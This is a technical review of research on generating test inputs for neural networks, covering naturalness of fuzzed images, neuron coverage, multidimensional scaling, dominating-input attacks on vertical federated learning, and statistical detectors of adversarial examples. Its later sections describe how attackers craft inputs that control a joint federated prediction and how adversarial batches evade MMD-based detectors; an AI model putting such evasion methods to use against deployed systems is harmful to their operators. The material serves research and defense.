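Automatic checkers usually accept images from fuzzers that mutate a generative model's latent variables. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) had people judge such images instead. They used the same search method with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. The search kept every latent variable within the range seen in training. Two people judged each image that caused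 a failure, and 364 people took part overall.

The table gives results for the larger of two mutation sizes. The first number in each cell is the share of failures that both people assigned to one of the task's categories. The second is the share that also kept the intended label, and so exposed a genuine error.

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74% / 36% | 70% / 44% | 40% / 14% |
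| House numbers | 39% / 12% | 36% / 18% | 23% / 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% / 10% | 32% / 7% | 62% / 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 100% / 64% | 84% / 27% | 94% / 53% |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 80% / 60% | 87% / 44% | 100% / 86% |

The percentages are shares of all failures, so the remainder includes images on which the two people disagreed. Riccio and Tonella left such images out, which is less strict, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Some groups are also very small, such as the VAE's teddy bears, with only 14 images.

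Even so, most of the failures on house numbers were useless as evidence of an error. The diffusion model produced 95 images that fooled the network, but both people agreed on the intended digit in only four. The limits on the latent variables did not prevent this because, like other forms of bounded mutation, they still allow unusual combinations.

Searching for failures makes the problem worse because the search keeps only the images that the network does not label as intended. If an image has turned into another digit and the network classifies it correctly, the search keeps it as a failure. A generator could therefore produce mostly good digits, and the search would still collect the bad ones.

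### Whether chasing coverage makes inputs less natural

If unusual images are the easiest way to cause new behavior in a network, the coverage signal will steer the search away from the data distribution.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this directly. They started with two gradient-based attacks, which try to fool the network while keeping the change to the image small, and added a term that rewards images for activating a layer's neurons more evenly. This raises neuron coverage by activating neurons that were inactive. By varying the term's weight and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each.

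They measured naturalness with two automatic scores, the Fréchet inception distance described earlier and the Inception Score, which is high when a standard classifier is confident about each image and the set contains many categories. They used CIFAR-10 and road scenes from a car's camera, but left out MNIST because both scores rely on features of natural photographs.

Higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 correlations, which spanned four networks, two attacks, four activation thresholds and two naturalness scores. Only one correlation showed a strong link between higher coverage and more natural images. In one comparison, a test set with 33 percent coverage had a Fréchet distance of 2.96 and looked clearly more distorted than a set with 29 percent coverage and a distance of 0.10.

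Harel-Canada and colleagues write that raising coverage invariably worsened the Fréchet distance, but 8 of the 32 correlations in their table have the opposite sign. None of these 8 is larger than 0.31. More than half of the results for one attack were not statistically significant, which they attribute to the attack's tight cap on pixel changes. The 64 results overlap because the same images appear under several thresholds and both scores.

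The experiment is most informative about methods that use gradients to increase coverage. DeepHunter uses coverage only to select among images randomly transformed within fixed limits, so its coverage signal can distort them less. But Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined images from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a tool for testing self-driving software. Many road scenes had turned completely white but were still labeled with their original steering angles.

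Raising coverage can also skew a test set toward one class. In one trial, the researchers began with 30 correctly classified images of each digit. After they raised coverage by about 40 percent, the network labelled 45 percent of the images as 8s. Ordinary 8s activate more neurons than other digits do, so making an image resemble an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

The average success rate of the attacks also fell, from 65 to 35 percent, as the weight of the coverage term rose from zero to its maximum. This fits with *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper based on preliminary experiments, which suggests that the faults credited to high coverage come mostly from the part of the search that looks for adversarial inputs.

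### The case for keeping unfamiliar tests

In *DistXplore*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) reject the premise used so far, that an out-of-distribution test is a defect in the fuzzer. They argue that training data are a small sample of everything that belongs to a task, and that people will give a deployed digit reader handwriting unlike any in the sample. They show images that the VAE check of Dola and colleagues rejects but that are still easy to read. If testers discard such images, they never learn how the network handles them.

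Results in *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) support this view. The paper adds a third group, "deviating", to in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Deviating images keep their meaning but look different from the training data, such as a blurred dress or a 7 with thick strokes. On a mix of ordinary and deviating images, including brightened, rotated and zoomed ones, the networks tested averaged 49 percent accuracy. Retraining with blurred copies of the training images raised the average to 80 percent. The networks had failed on these images because they lacked suitable training examples, and developers could use the failures to identify which examples to add.

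Xiao and colleagues go further and treat distance from the training data as a sign of a good test. They trained a separate network to place similar images close together, then measured how well distance from the training images separated each tool's tests from ordinary data. The AUC averaged 0.52 for DLFuzz and 0.60 for DeepXplore, and 0.68 and 0.79 for two newer test generators, ADAPT and RobOT. They would therefore consider RobOT's tests the best of the four because they are the most unusual, while Dola and colleagues would presumably count the same distance against those tests.

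Distance alone doesn't show whether a set of inputs is varied or useful. A thousand copies of one bizarre image would have an AUC near 1 without being either, while a varied set of digits in ordinary handwriting would score about 0.5. The AUC also depends on which features the separate network has learned to detect, and a network trained to respond to blur may not respond to faint noise. The AUC for DLFuzz's digits was 0.54, close to guessing, although PixelCNN++ had rejected every digit DLFuzz made in the earlier study.

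DistXplore, a tool by Wang and colleagues, mutates a whole set of images from one category, say 3s, and computes the MMD between that set and the training images of another category, say 8s. It compares the two sets using the outputs of the network's last layer before the probabilities. To find errors that are hard to detect, it lowers the MMD until the network's outputs for the 3s are distributed much like those for genuine 8s. To find varied tests for retraining, it collects sets at many distances from the other categories.

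In experiments on ten networks, DistXplore found at least twice as many errors on average as the best competing tool, and retraining on its tests improved accuracy by 5.2 percent more than the alternatives did. But Wang and colleagues define a valid test as one within a set distance of its seed, so their tool mostly explores images close to existing ones, even though their argument is about digits in new handwriting.

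Much of the disagreement depends on how the finished system handles unfamiliar inputs. Dola and colleagues propose placing a detector in front of the network, so that out-of-distribution inputs produce an error message instead of an answer. Testers would then test the network only on inputs that the detector accepts, and test the detector itself on a wider range. In such a system, misreading a speckled 7 is not a fault in the network if the detector would have rejected the image. Most networks have no such detector and produce an answer for any input, so if they misread a readable 7, their users may encounter that error.

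The arrangement also depends on how many failing inputs the detector stops. Wang and colleagues tested an existing defense that flags an input if an attack can easily change the model's answer to it. The defense caught almost all the failing inputs from ordinary adversarial attacks and from tools designed to stay in-distribution, but only 66 percent of those from DistXplore.

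## Multidimensional scaling of fuzzed inputs in federated learning

Researchers also judge closeness by eye, using plots that show each input as a dot on a plane. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) drew such plots in *ADI* (short for "adversarial dominating input") for attacks on models that several organizations run together. The altered inputs lay among the ordinary ones, and Pang and colleagues concluded that the two would be hard to tell apart by data distribution or by the distances between points. The plots were made with multidimensional scaling, so how much the overlap proves depends on that method.

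### From distances to a plot

Multidimensional scaling, which some paper titles shorten to MDS, starts from the distances between objects and looks for positions that reproduce them. *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (2019) illustrates this with cities. From nothing but the road distances between them, the method draws a map on which the straight-line distances match the road distances as well as possible. For images or other inputs, it works like this:

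1. Compute the distance Dᵢⱼ between every pair of inputs i and j, for example the L2 distance between their pixels. For 1,000 inputs, this gives 499,500 distances.
2. Give each input a position on the plane.
3. Measure the distances dᵢⱼ between these positions and compare them with Dᵢⱼ.
4. Move the positions to reduce the mismatch, and repeat the last two steps until no small move helps.

Stress measures the mismatch. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap*, give a common version,

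stress = √[ Σ (Dᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ Dᵢⱼ² ],

where both sums run over all pairs. It is zero if the plot reproduces every distance exactly.

Some stress is usually unavoidable. Four objects that are all at distance 1 from one another form a pyramid with triangular faces in three dimensions, but no flat layout keeps all the distances equal. The best one is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21, which has a stress of about 0.17. *Complex systems* (2016) points out that there is no general rule for what counts as a good value. It also describes stress per point, which shows how well the plot represents the distances to a single object.

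Classical scaling replaces the trial and error with an exact calculation. It converts the squared distances into a table with the entries

bᵢⱼ = −½ (Dᵢⱼ² − rᵢ − rⱼ + m),

where rᵢ is the average squared distance from object i to all the objects, including itself, and m is the average of all the squared distances. The next step is to find the eigenvectors of this table. Each eigenvector lists one number per object, and its eigenvalue λ measures how widely the objects spread along that axis. An eigenvector of length 1 multiplied by √λ gives one coordinate for every object. The two largest eigenvalues supply the two axes of the plot.

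Suppose three towns lie along a straight road, each 2 kilometers from the next. The squared distances are 4, 4 and 16. The formula gives 4 for each outer town paired with itself, −4 for the two outer towns paired with each other, and 0 for every pair that includes the middle town. The only nonzero eigenvalue is 8, and the coordinates are 2, 0 and −2, which recover the towns' positions.

If the distances are L2 distances, classical scaling gives the same plot as principal component analysis, the method used to plot XMutant's digits. Ghojogh and colleagues prove this by showing that bᵢⱼ then equals the inner product of inputs i and j after subtracting the mean. *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2014) describes the goal of both methods as finding the projection with the largest variance. A feature that varies little therefore contributes little to the plot, even if it is the only one a fuzzer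 changed.

Metric scaling minimizes the stress directly and has no exact formula. The documentation page *sklearn.manifold.smacof*, from the Python library scikit-learn, describes the usual algorithm, which starts from an initial layout and never increases the stress at any step. It can still get stuck in a layout that no small move improves, even though a very different layout would fit better. Damrich and Kobak (2026), in *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data*, note that there are many such layouts, so the final plot depends on the starting one. The scikit-learn function documented in *sklearn.manifold.MDS* therefore runs the algorithm four times by default, from different starting layouts, and keeps the result with the lowest stress.

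Non-metric scaling is less strict and tries to preserve only the order of the distances, from smallest to largest.

### Differences that a plot can hide

Suppose ordinary inputs have three independent features. Two have a standard deviation of 10, and the third has a standard deviation of 0.1. A fuzzer leaves the first two alone and adds 1 to the third. The average squared distance between two ordinary inputs is

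2 × (10² + 10² + 0.1²) = 400.02,

so a typical distance is 20. Between an ordinary input and a fuzzed one, the average squared distance is 401.02 and a typical distance is about 20.025. The fuzzer has changed the typical distance by only 0.025, while individual distances range from almost 0 to more than 40.

The two clouds of dots therefore overlap almost completely on a plane. With equal numbers of ordinary and fuzzed inputs, a plot that ignores the third feature has a stress of about 0.002, so it reproduces the distances almost perfectly. Yet a detector could separate the two groups by flagging every input whose third feature is more than 0.5 above the ordinary mean. This threshold is five standard deviations from each group's mean, so if the feature is normally distributed, the detector misclassifies about 3 in 10 million inputs of each kind.

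Rescaling would reveal this fuzzer. If the tester first divides each feature by its standard deviation among ordinary inputs, the fuzzed inputs shift by 10 units along a feature that normally varies by about 1, and the plot shows two separate clouds. Rescaling is less reliable when a fuzzer produces unusual combinations of features, such as a tall person with short arms, because each feature may keep its usual spread.

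Metric scaling has another problem when inputs have many features. Random differences across many features average out, so most pairs of inputs are nearly the same distance apart. If all the distances are exactly equal and the number of points is very large, the best layout is a disk that is densest near its edge. Its radius is π/4 times the common distance, and its stress is √(1 − π²/12), or about 0.42. Damrich and Kobak extend this earlier result to real datasets, whose distances are only roughly equal. They prove that the best layout stays close to the same disk, whatever other structure the data contain.

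In one test, they added 1,000 dimensions of noise to 5,000 points that formed three well-separated clusters in two dimensions. Classical scaling still showed the clusters clearly. Metric scaling separated them only weakly when it started from the classical layout, and usually failed to when it started from random positions. Its stress was 0.40, close to that of the disk. Non-metric scaling separated the clusters well.

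Non-metric scaling can tolerate many more noisy features than metric scaling. If the clusters are a distance D apart and the noise in each extra feature has standard deviation σ, metric scaling breaks down when the number of noisy features is on the order of D²/σ², and non-metric scaling when it is on the order of D⁴/σ⁴. With D = 10 and σ = 1, these are 100 and 10,000.

Damrich and Kobak also applied the methods to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where metric scaling had a stress of 0.36. To check how well the plots preserved the overall structure, they compared each sampled image with one from the nearer half of the collection and one from the farther half. Metric scaling kept the two in the right order in 77 percent of cases, classical scaling in 72 percent and non-metric scaling in 82 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. The plots therefore distort many of the distances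 between ordinary images, even without fuzzed ones.

### Vertical federated learning

Pang and colleagues' plots show inputs to vertical federated learning systems, in which organizations that hold different information about the same people train a joint model without sharing their data. In the paper's main example, a bank and a financial technology company predict a customer's credit score. Each runs a local model on its part of the customer's record and sends the output to a coordinator, which combines the outputs into a joint prediction.

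In horizontal federated learning, by contrast, participants hold the same features for different people. Each participant has a complete copy of the model and can make predictions alone, so a dishonest participant cannot interfere with another's prediction by submitting a strange input.

The simplest vertical model in the paper is a logistic regression. If a is the weighted sum of the company's features and b the weighted sum of the bank's, the model predicts good credit with probability

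p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b)).

SplitNN, a more flexible version, gives each participant its own neural network. The coordinator joins the networks' outputs into one list and feeds it to another network. Pang and colleagues also built a system of this kind that answers questions about pictures, where one participant holds the pictures and the other asks the questions.

### Dominating inputs

One participant can sometimes make the other's information irrelevant. Suppose b lies between −3 and 3 for almost every customer, and the company submits features that make a equal to 10. Then a + b lies between 7 and 13, so the predicted probability of good credit is above 0.999 whatever the bank's data.

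Pang and colleagues call the company's input in such a case a dominating input. In theory, an input dominates if the variance of the joint output, over all the inputs that the other participant might supply, is below some small number. In practice, they test an input x by computing

r(x) = (other party's test inputs for which the joint prediction is the attacker's label) / (all of the other party's test inputs),

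and they count x as dominating if r(x) is at least 95 percent or, under a stricter threshold, 99 percent.

Besides controlling the answer, the attacker may receive a higher payment, since participants are often paid according to how much their data contributed to a prediction. Pang and colleagues used the output's sensitivity to each side's features as a rough measure of contribution. They estimated that the attacker's share on MNIST rose from 0.43 with normal inputs to 0.83 with dominating ones.

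An ordinary adversarial input is usually not dominating, because it fools the model only when combined with one particular input from the other side. At the 95 percent threshold, the fast gradient sign method made only 0.2 percent of the attacker's MNIST inputs dominating, compared with 34.5 percent for a gradient method designed for the purpose.

For logistic regression and a simple form of SplitNN, Pang and colleagues prove that a dominating input always exists if the attacker's features have any weight in the model and the attacker can change them without limit. Their proof for limited changes requires additional conditions on the permitted range.

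Dominating inputs can also be ordinary samples from the data distribution, especially when one participant holds most of the information. When each participant held half of the 28 columns of an MNIST image, 0.87 percent of the unaltered left halves dominated at the 95 percent threshold. When the left-hand participant held 19 columns, 72.4 percent of its unaltered inputs did, presumably because most digits are recognizable from two-thirds of the image.

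### Finding dominating inputs by gradients and by fuzzing

A dishonest participant, A, can create a dominating input by following gradients. The method looks for a change that makes the following sum small:

α × (B's saliency score) + β × (error relative to the attacker's label),

where B is the other participant and α and β set the importance of each part. The saliency score measures how sensitive the output is to B's features. It equals Σ |∂V/∂xₖ|, where the sum runs over B's features and V is the variance of the model's scores for the different labels. If the score is low, a small change in B's input has little effect.

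A cannot compute this derivative without access to B's model, but can estimate it by comparing the joint predictions for a record and a slightly altered copy. In the attack Pang and colleagues describe, a few customers cooperate with A by submitting such records to B. In their experiments, 20 sample inputs were enough. On MNIST, estimated gradients produced dominating inputs in 33.9 percent of cases, almost as often as exact gradients. The rate fell to 15.5 percent when A knew only the ranges of B's features and had to generate the 20 inputs randomly.

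For developers who want to check their own system, Pang and colleagues designed a fuzzer that keeps B's inputs hidden from A but needs B's cooperation. Its general loop resembles that of other fuzzers, but it uses B's saliency score instead of a coverage signal:

1. Choose one of A's inputs from the queue. The target label is the one that the joint model originally gave it.
2. Add random noise to the input.
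3. Pair the result with each of 20 inputs that B holds. After each prediction, compute a saliency map, which scores how strongly each of A's features influenced the answer.
4. If the answer is the target label, add 0.2 times the map to A's input. Otherwise, weaken the features that this map highlights but the original map did not.
5. If the joint prediction stays at the target label as B's inputs vary, save A's input as dominating.
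6. If it does not, but B's saliency score has fallen, put the mutant in the queue for further mutation.

The fuzzer chooses an input up to 5,000 times and gives it 20 mutations each time. A falling saliency score indicates progress toward the specific failure this fuzzer is meant to find, whereas a coverage signal rewards any new behavior. However, the score reflects only small changes in B's input, so the fuzzer still has to test a mutant against several different inputs.

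B reveals only one number for its saliency, which limits what A can learn about B's data. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage is still theoretically possible.

Twenty inputs from B are enough because the changes that work against different inputs point in similar directions. On MNIST, changes that Pang and colleagues rebuilt from only five main directions dominated more than 80 percent of B's inputs. Using more inputs makes each mutation better informed but slower. In 12-hour runs, the fuzzer found the most dominating inputs with 15 to 20 of B's inputs on MNIST and 20 to 50 on CIFAR-10.

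### What the fuzzer found

Pang and colleagues tested six datasets and split each one's features between two participants. The last two columns of the table show how many dominating inputs the fuzzer found at each threshold.

| Dataset | A's features | B's features | Seeds | Hours | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE (tagged photographs) | 634 image features | 1,000 text features | 1,000 | 12 | 176 | 98 |
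| Credit (bank customers' payment records) | 13 | 10 | 500 | 2 | 235 | 136 |
| Vehicle (four types of vehicle) | 9 | 9 | 500 | 2 | 392 | 157 |
| MNIST | Left half of each digit | Right half | 1,000 | 12 | 113 | 86 |
| VQA v2.0 (questions about pictures) | Pictures | Questions | 1,000 | 12 | – | 93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,752 features from the left half | 10,752 from the right half | 1,000 | 12 | 773 | 61 |

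VQA has no result for the 95 percent threshold because each picture comes with only a few questions, usually 3 to 10. A picture counts as dominating only if it controls the answer to all of them.

The paper reports 2,320 dominating inputs in 92 hours. These totals are consistent with separate campaigns for the two thresholds, with 1,689 inputs in 40 hours at 95 percent and 631 in 52 hours at 99 percent.

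The fuzzer removes a seed once it has led to a dominating input, so the dominating inputs come from many seeds rather than being near-copies from a few. The counts can also be read as success rates per seed, which at the 95 percent threshold are about 77 percent on CIFAR-10 but only 11 percent on MNIST.

The Credit result is less impressive than it looks. One in four of A's unaltered Credit inputs dominated at the 95 percent threshold, so 500 random seeds would include about 125 dominating inputs before any mutation. Pang and colleagues regard these inputs as likely false positives, because the task has only two labels and many inputs lead to the same answer anyway. On MNIST, 1,000 random seeds would include only about nine dominating inputs.

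Fuzzing also finds fewer dominating inputs when more organizations take part and A holds a smaller share of the features. On MNIST, the number of dominating inputs at the 95 percent threshold fell from 113 with two participants to 44 with three and 9 with five. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 773 to 169 and then 38 over the same participant counts.

Developers can retrain the joint model on the dominating inputs. In a preliminary experiment at the 95 percent threshold, this removed 64.2 percent of the known dominating inputs on MNIST and 94.0 percent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, rising by 0.04 percentage points on MNIST and falling by 0.62 on CIFAR-10. But Pang and colleagues tested the retrained models on the same inputs they had used for retraining, so the result does not show how easily an attacker could find new ones. Retraining works by giving B more influence,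 which the researchers warn could help B dominate the prediction if B later turned dishonest.

Standard adversarial training, in which developers train the model on ordinary adversarial inputs, offered little protection. The gradient attack's success rate at the 95 percent threshold fell only from 34.5 to 33.4 percent on MNIST and rose from 87.6 to 96.0 percent on Credit.

### How close the inputs are to ordinary data

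Both the fuzzer and the more cautious version of the gradient attack use bounded mutation. With exact gradients and the 95 percent threshold, bounded mutation reduced the attack's success rate from 92.9 to 34.5 percent on MNIST, but only from 99.6 to 98.9 percent on CIFAR-10.

The paper sets the limit for each feature at its "variance" in the standard data. Variance is in squared units, so it does not make sense as a limit on a change. Suppose a pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 80 on a scale from 0 to 255. Its variance is 6,400, which would permit any change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same pixel has a standard deviation of 0.31 and a variance of 0.098, which would permit a change of only about a third of a standard deviation. Pang and colleagues may have meant the standard deviation, which would give the same limit on both scales, but the paper does not make this clear. Either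 limit would still allow unusual combinations of features.

One set of plots shows gradient-made inputs at the 99 percent threshold, and another shows fuzzed inputs. In both, the altered inputs lie close to ordinary ones. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a two-dimensional plot may not reflect the real distances, so they ran multidimensional scaling several times on the gradient-made inputs and got consistent results.

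Metric scaling can produce different results from different starting layouts, so consistent plots across repeated runs suggest that an unlucky start did not cause the overlap. Repeated runs cannot show what is lost in the projection, however, because they all use the same distances. In the example with three features, a thousand runs would show the same overlap, even though the simple threshold would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

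The overlap is also less informative because the inputs have so many features. Half an MNIST digit has 392 pixels, and each participant's CIFAR-10 input has 10,752 features. If Pang and colleagues used metric scaling, it may have pushed the ordinary and altered inputs toward the same disk. They do not report the stress of their plots, which would have helped readers judge this. The lack of a gap between the two groups is only weak evidence that they were alike, although a clear gap would have been good evidence that they differed.

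Pang and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish dominating inputs from normal ones, using equal numbers of each, but they did this only for gradient-made inputs. Its AUC was 0.54, close to guessing. This is a more direct test than the plot because the classifier could learn to use even a small difference between the two groups.

The paper gives only this figure, without naming the dataset or the number of inputs used in the test. An AUC of 0.54 could easily be due to chance with 200 test inputs of each kind, but would be clear evidence of a small difference with 2,000. The result may not apply to the fuzzed inputs, because the fuzzer adds random noise and parts of saliency maps, which may leave different traces than a gradient method does. The evidence that the fuzzed inputs stay close to the data consists of the plots, a few example images and the limit on each feature.

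These comparisons also use only A's part of the input. A plausible left half of a 7 stops being plausible when the attack joins it to the right half of a 2. Pang and colleagues found some combinations that looked like reasonable digits and still received the attacker's label, but they describe these as challenging to make. In a real system, no participant sees both halves, so nobody can directly check whether they fit together.

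### Detecting the attack from the local model's outputs

The coordinator receives the output of A's local model but not A's raw input. A small change to the input can therefore affect the coordinator only by changing this output, so the output is a promising place to look for an attack.

Pang and colleagues tested this idea with inputs generated using gradients and an equal number of normal inputs. They ran both through A's local model and grouped the outputs into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centers. They then labeled each cluster as normal or dominating based on the inputs in it. The table gives the average accuracy over ten repetitions.

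| Dataset | Accuracy at the 95% threshold | Accuracy at the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 74% | 82% |
| Credit | 72% | 77% |
| Vehicle | 85% | 89% |
| MNIST | 64% | 76% |
| VQA v2.0 | – | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 68% |

Accuracy was higher at the 99 percent threshold, probably because stronger domination usually requires larger changes. The classifier with an AUC of 0.54 used raw inputs, while the clustering used the local model's outputs, so the two results do not contradict each other.

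Random guessing would be right half the time, but the fair baseline may be slightly higher. The paper does not mention a separate test set. If the researchers measured accuracy on the inputs they used to mark the clusters, chance would give about 55 percent with a few hundred inputs in five clusters. The 57 percent for VQA is barely above that baseline.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how many attacks the detector missed. On CIFAR-10 at the 95 percent threshold, accuracy was 60 percent and the F-measure was 33 percent, which implies that the detector caught roughly a fifth of the dominating inputs and raised almost no false alarms. To use such a detector, B would need A's local outputs, which these systems normally encrypt, and known dominating inputs to label the clusters.

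In *VTarbel*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) later tested the gradient attack against two detectors that need no examples of attacks. Both examine the combined outputs of the local models. One is an autoencoder that rejects outputs it rebuilds badly, like the VAE checks on images. The other estimates an output's density from its similarity to outputs seen in training. Tan and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of the anomaly scores for the training data.

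They gave the attacker generous conditions, including access to the coordinator's model and the other participant's raw data. On Fashion MNIST, the attack gave 98 percent of test inputs the attacker's label without a detector and 16 percent with the autoencoder. The next table shows how much the results varied. The "honest" column gives the share of inputs that received that same label when nobody attacked and the autoencoder was running. A rejected input counts as a failed attack.

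| Data and local model | Honest | Attack against the autoencoder | Attack against the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 9% | 14% | 16% |
| Fashion MNIST, small network | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 9% | 75% | 77% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs in ten categories), VGG13 | 9% | 40% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 9% | 61% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 3% | 0.01% | 5% |
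| TREC (short questions), DistilBERT | 16% | 15% | 13% |
| IMDB (film reviews), DistilBERT | 45% | 83% | 55% |

For CIFAR-100, an attack counts as successful if the attacker's label is among the model's five most likely answers. The autoencoder stopped almost every attack, even though this standard makes it easier for attacks to succeed. On CIFAR-10, most attacks succeeded with either detector in place.

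Tan and colleagues attribute the failures to the attacks' excessive optimization, which pushes the local outputs into regions that normal data rarely reach. An attack that stops as soon as an input dominates, or that changes each feature less, might be harder to detect. Neither paper tested output-based detectors on fuzzed inputs.

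## Tests of detectors that compare inputs with the data

A detector's results in a published test depend heavily on whether it judges inputs in batches or one at a time, and on whether the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and tries only to fool the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's parameters and tries to fool both. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

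### Early tests on batches

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used MMD to compare batches of adversarial inputs with ordinary data. The attacks were zero-knowledge, and every input in a suspect batch was adversarial. For each batch size, they ran the test 200 times at a 5 percent significance level and called detection reliable only if they found a difference in every run. The table shows how many adversarial inputs were needed for reliable detection.

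| Attack | MNIST | Android apps (malware or harmless) | Medical samples (cancer or control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Saliency map attack, which changes a few influential features | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a linear classifier | 10 | 10 | not tested |
| Attack on a decision tree | missed even with 500 | 50 | 50 |

Some of these detections were easy because the Android app features can only be 0 or 1, and two of the attacks left fractions in them. A simple format check would have caught those inputs.

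The decision-tree attack changed an average of one pixel per digit. Its maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the training data was 0.10, about the same as for unaltered test images. The fast gradient sign method, which could change every pixel by 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, had an MMD of 0.60. But blurring unattacked images raised the MMD to 1.02. A large MMD therefore shows that a batch is unusual, but the cause may be something other than an attack, such as an out-of-focus camera.

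Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs must have a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This is reasonable for a batch that contains only errors, since an accurate classifier gets most ordinary inputs right. But each input may still plausibly come from the data distribution, like the rendered scenes that fooled Madan and colleagues' networks.

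Grosse and colleagues found that the MMD test did not work well on single inputs, so they retrained the classifier with an extra category for adversarial inputs. On MNIST, the retrained classifier flagged more than 99 percent of the inputs from the fast gradient sign method and 84 percent of those from the saliency map attack. Its training data included examples of both attacks, which gave it an advantage over a detector trained only on ordinary data.

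### A stronger attack on the same test

Carlini and Wagner repeated the MMD test with their own attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer. The attack was again zero-knowledge. With 100 adversarial digits, they found no significant difference from ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, they found none even with all 10,000 test images.

The size of the changes probably explains much of this. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.275 moves it an L2 distance of 7.7, or less if some pixels are already fully black or white. Carlini and Wagner's attack moved digits by an average of 2.05. Against one CIFAR-10 network, the average was only 0.169. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that is a change of about 0.003 each, less than one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary photographs differ from each other by far more, so a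 change this small is hard to detect by comparing pixels.

Carlini and Wagner also tested a detector that judges one input at a time. It estimates an image's density by comparing its activations in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images that have the label the network assigned to it. This detector caught the zero-knowledge attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial image had a higher estimated density than the original in 80 percent of cases. An attack moves an image's activations toward those of another category, and on CIFAR-10 the new region was evidently more crowded than the original one for most images.

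On MNIST, a perfect-knowledge attacker could also evade this detector. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to their attack for any image with a density below the median for training images. The attack still succeeded, but its average L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which was large enough for people to start noticing the changes. An attacker who had only 5 percent of the training data, none of which the detector had used, did equally well.

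Retraining the classifier with an extra category helped even less. On MNIST, the retrained classifier caught 98.5 percent of zero-knowledge attacks, but a perfect-knowledge attack always succeeded and needed changes only 10 percent larger. On CIFAR-10, it caught 70 percent of zero-knowledge attacks but wrongly flagged 40 percent of ordinary images.

MNIST makes detection look easier than it is because its border pixels are almost always black. Carlini and Wagner found that another detector succeeded because of this property. The detector used principal component analysis to look for changes along directions in which ordinary digits hardly vary. In MNIST, these directions consist mostly of border pixels, which typical attacks turn slightly gray. The same method found no difference between ordinary and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, and an attacker can avoid detection on MNIST by not changing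 the image along those directions.

### Fitting a whole batch to the data

Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial inputs without significant changes. SAMMD, a test published in 2021, made one such change by computing MMD from a network's features instead of from pixels. It also uses half of the adversarial inputs to adjust its kernel to the attack and the other half for the test.

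In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) found that SAMMD, given 30 to 50 adversarial images, caught three standard zero-knowledge attacks on CIFAR-10 every time. One of these attacks measured its changes by L2 distance, as Carlini and Wagner's did. The 2017 failure was therefore partly due to comparing pixels.

Kaya and colleagues then designed the Statistical Indistinguishability Attack, which alters about 250 images together. It looks for changes that make the following sum small:

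γ × (MMD between the altered batch and ordinary images, added up over the network's layers) + (error relative to the attacker's chosen labels).

The attacker has full access to the classifier and knows that detectors may compare its features with those of ordinary images. Each pixel can change by at most 0.03. The constant γ sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection:

| γ | Images that received the attacker's label | Batches of 300 that SAMMD detected |
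|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

SAMMD flags up to 5 percent of ordinary batches by mistake. With γ at 32, it flagged adversarial batches only slightly more often than ordinary ones.

The attack has to match the distribution in every layer to evade tests on all of them. When Kaya and colleagues matched it only in the last hidden layer, SAMMD, which examines that layer, detected 1 percent of batches of 100 inputs, but MMD tests on most earlier layers still detected 80 to 100 percent. When they matched all the layers together, no layer's test detected more than 3 percent.

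Larger batches improved detection. SAMMD detected the attack 78 percent of the time with 1,000 adversarial images to adjust its kernel and another 1,000 for the test. The best test on a single layer detected it 27 percent of the time with 1,000 images. But a defender would rarely have that many adversarial images already separated from ordinary ones.

Kaya and colleagues also tried replacing MMD with a classifier trained to tell the altered images from ordinary ones, using 300 images for training and 300 for testing. It detected at most 6 percent of batches. This suggests that the attack did more than exploit a weakness specific to MMD, although a classifier trained on so few examples might miss a subtle difference.

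Attackers without access to the classifier did much worse. When Kaya and colleagues used one ResNet-50 network to create the adversarial images and another to test them, only 46 percent of the images received the attacker's label. The best single-layer test detected 84 percent of batches of 100, compared with 3 percent when the attacker had full access. The new attack was still harder to detect than an ordinary gradient attack with a similar success rate, which was detected every time.

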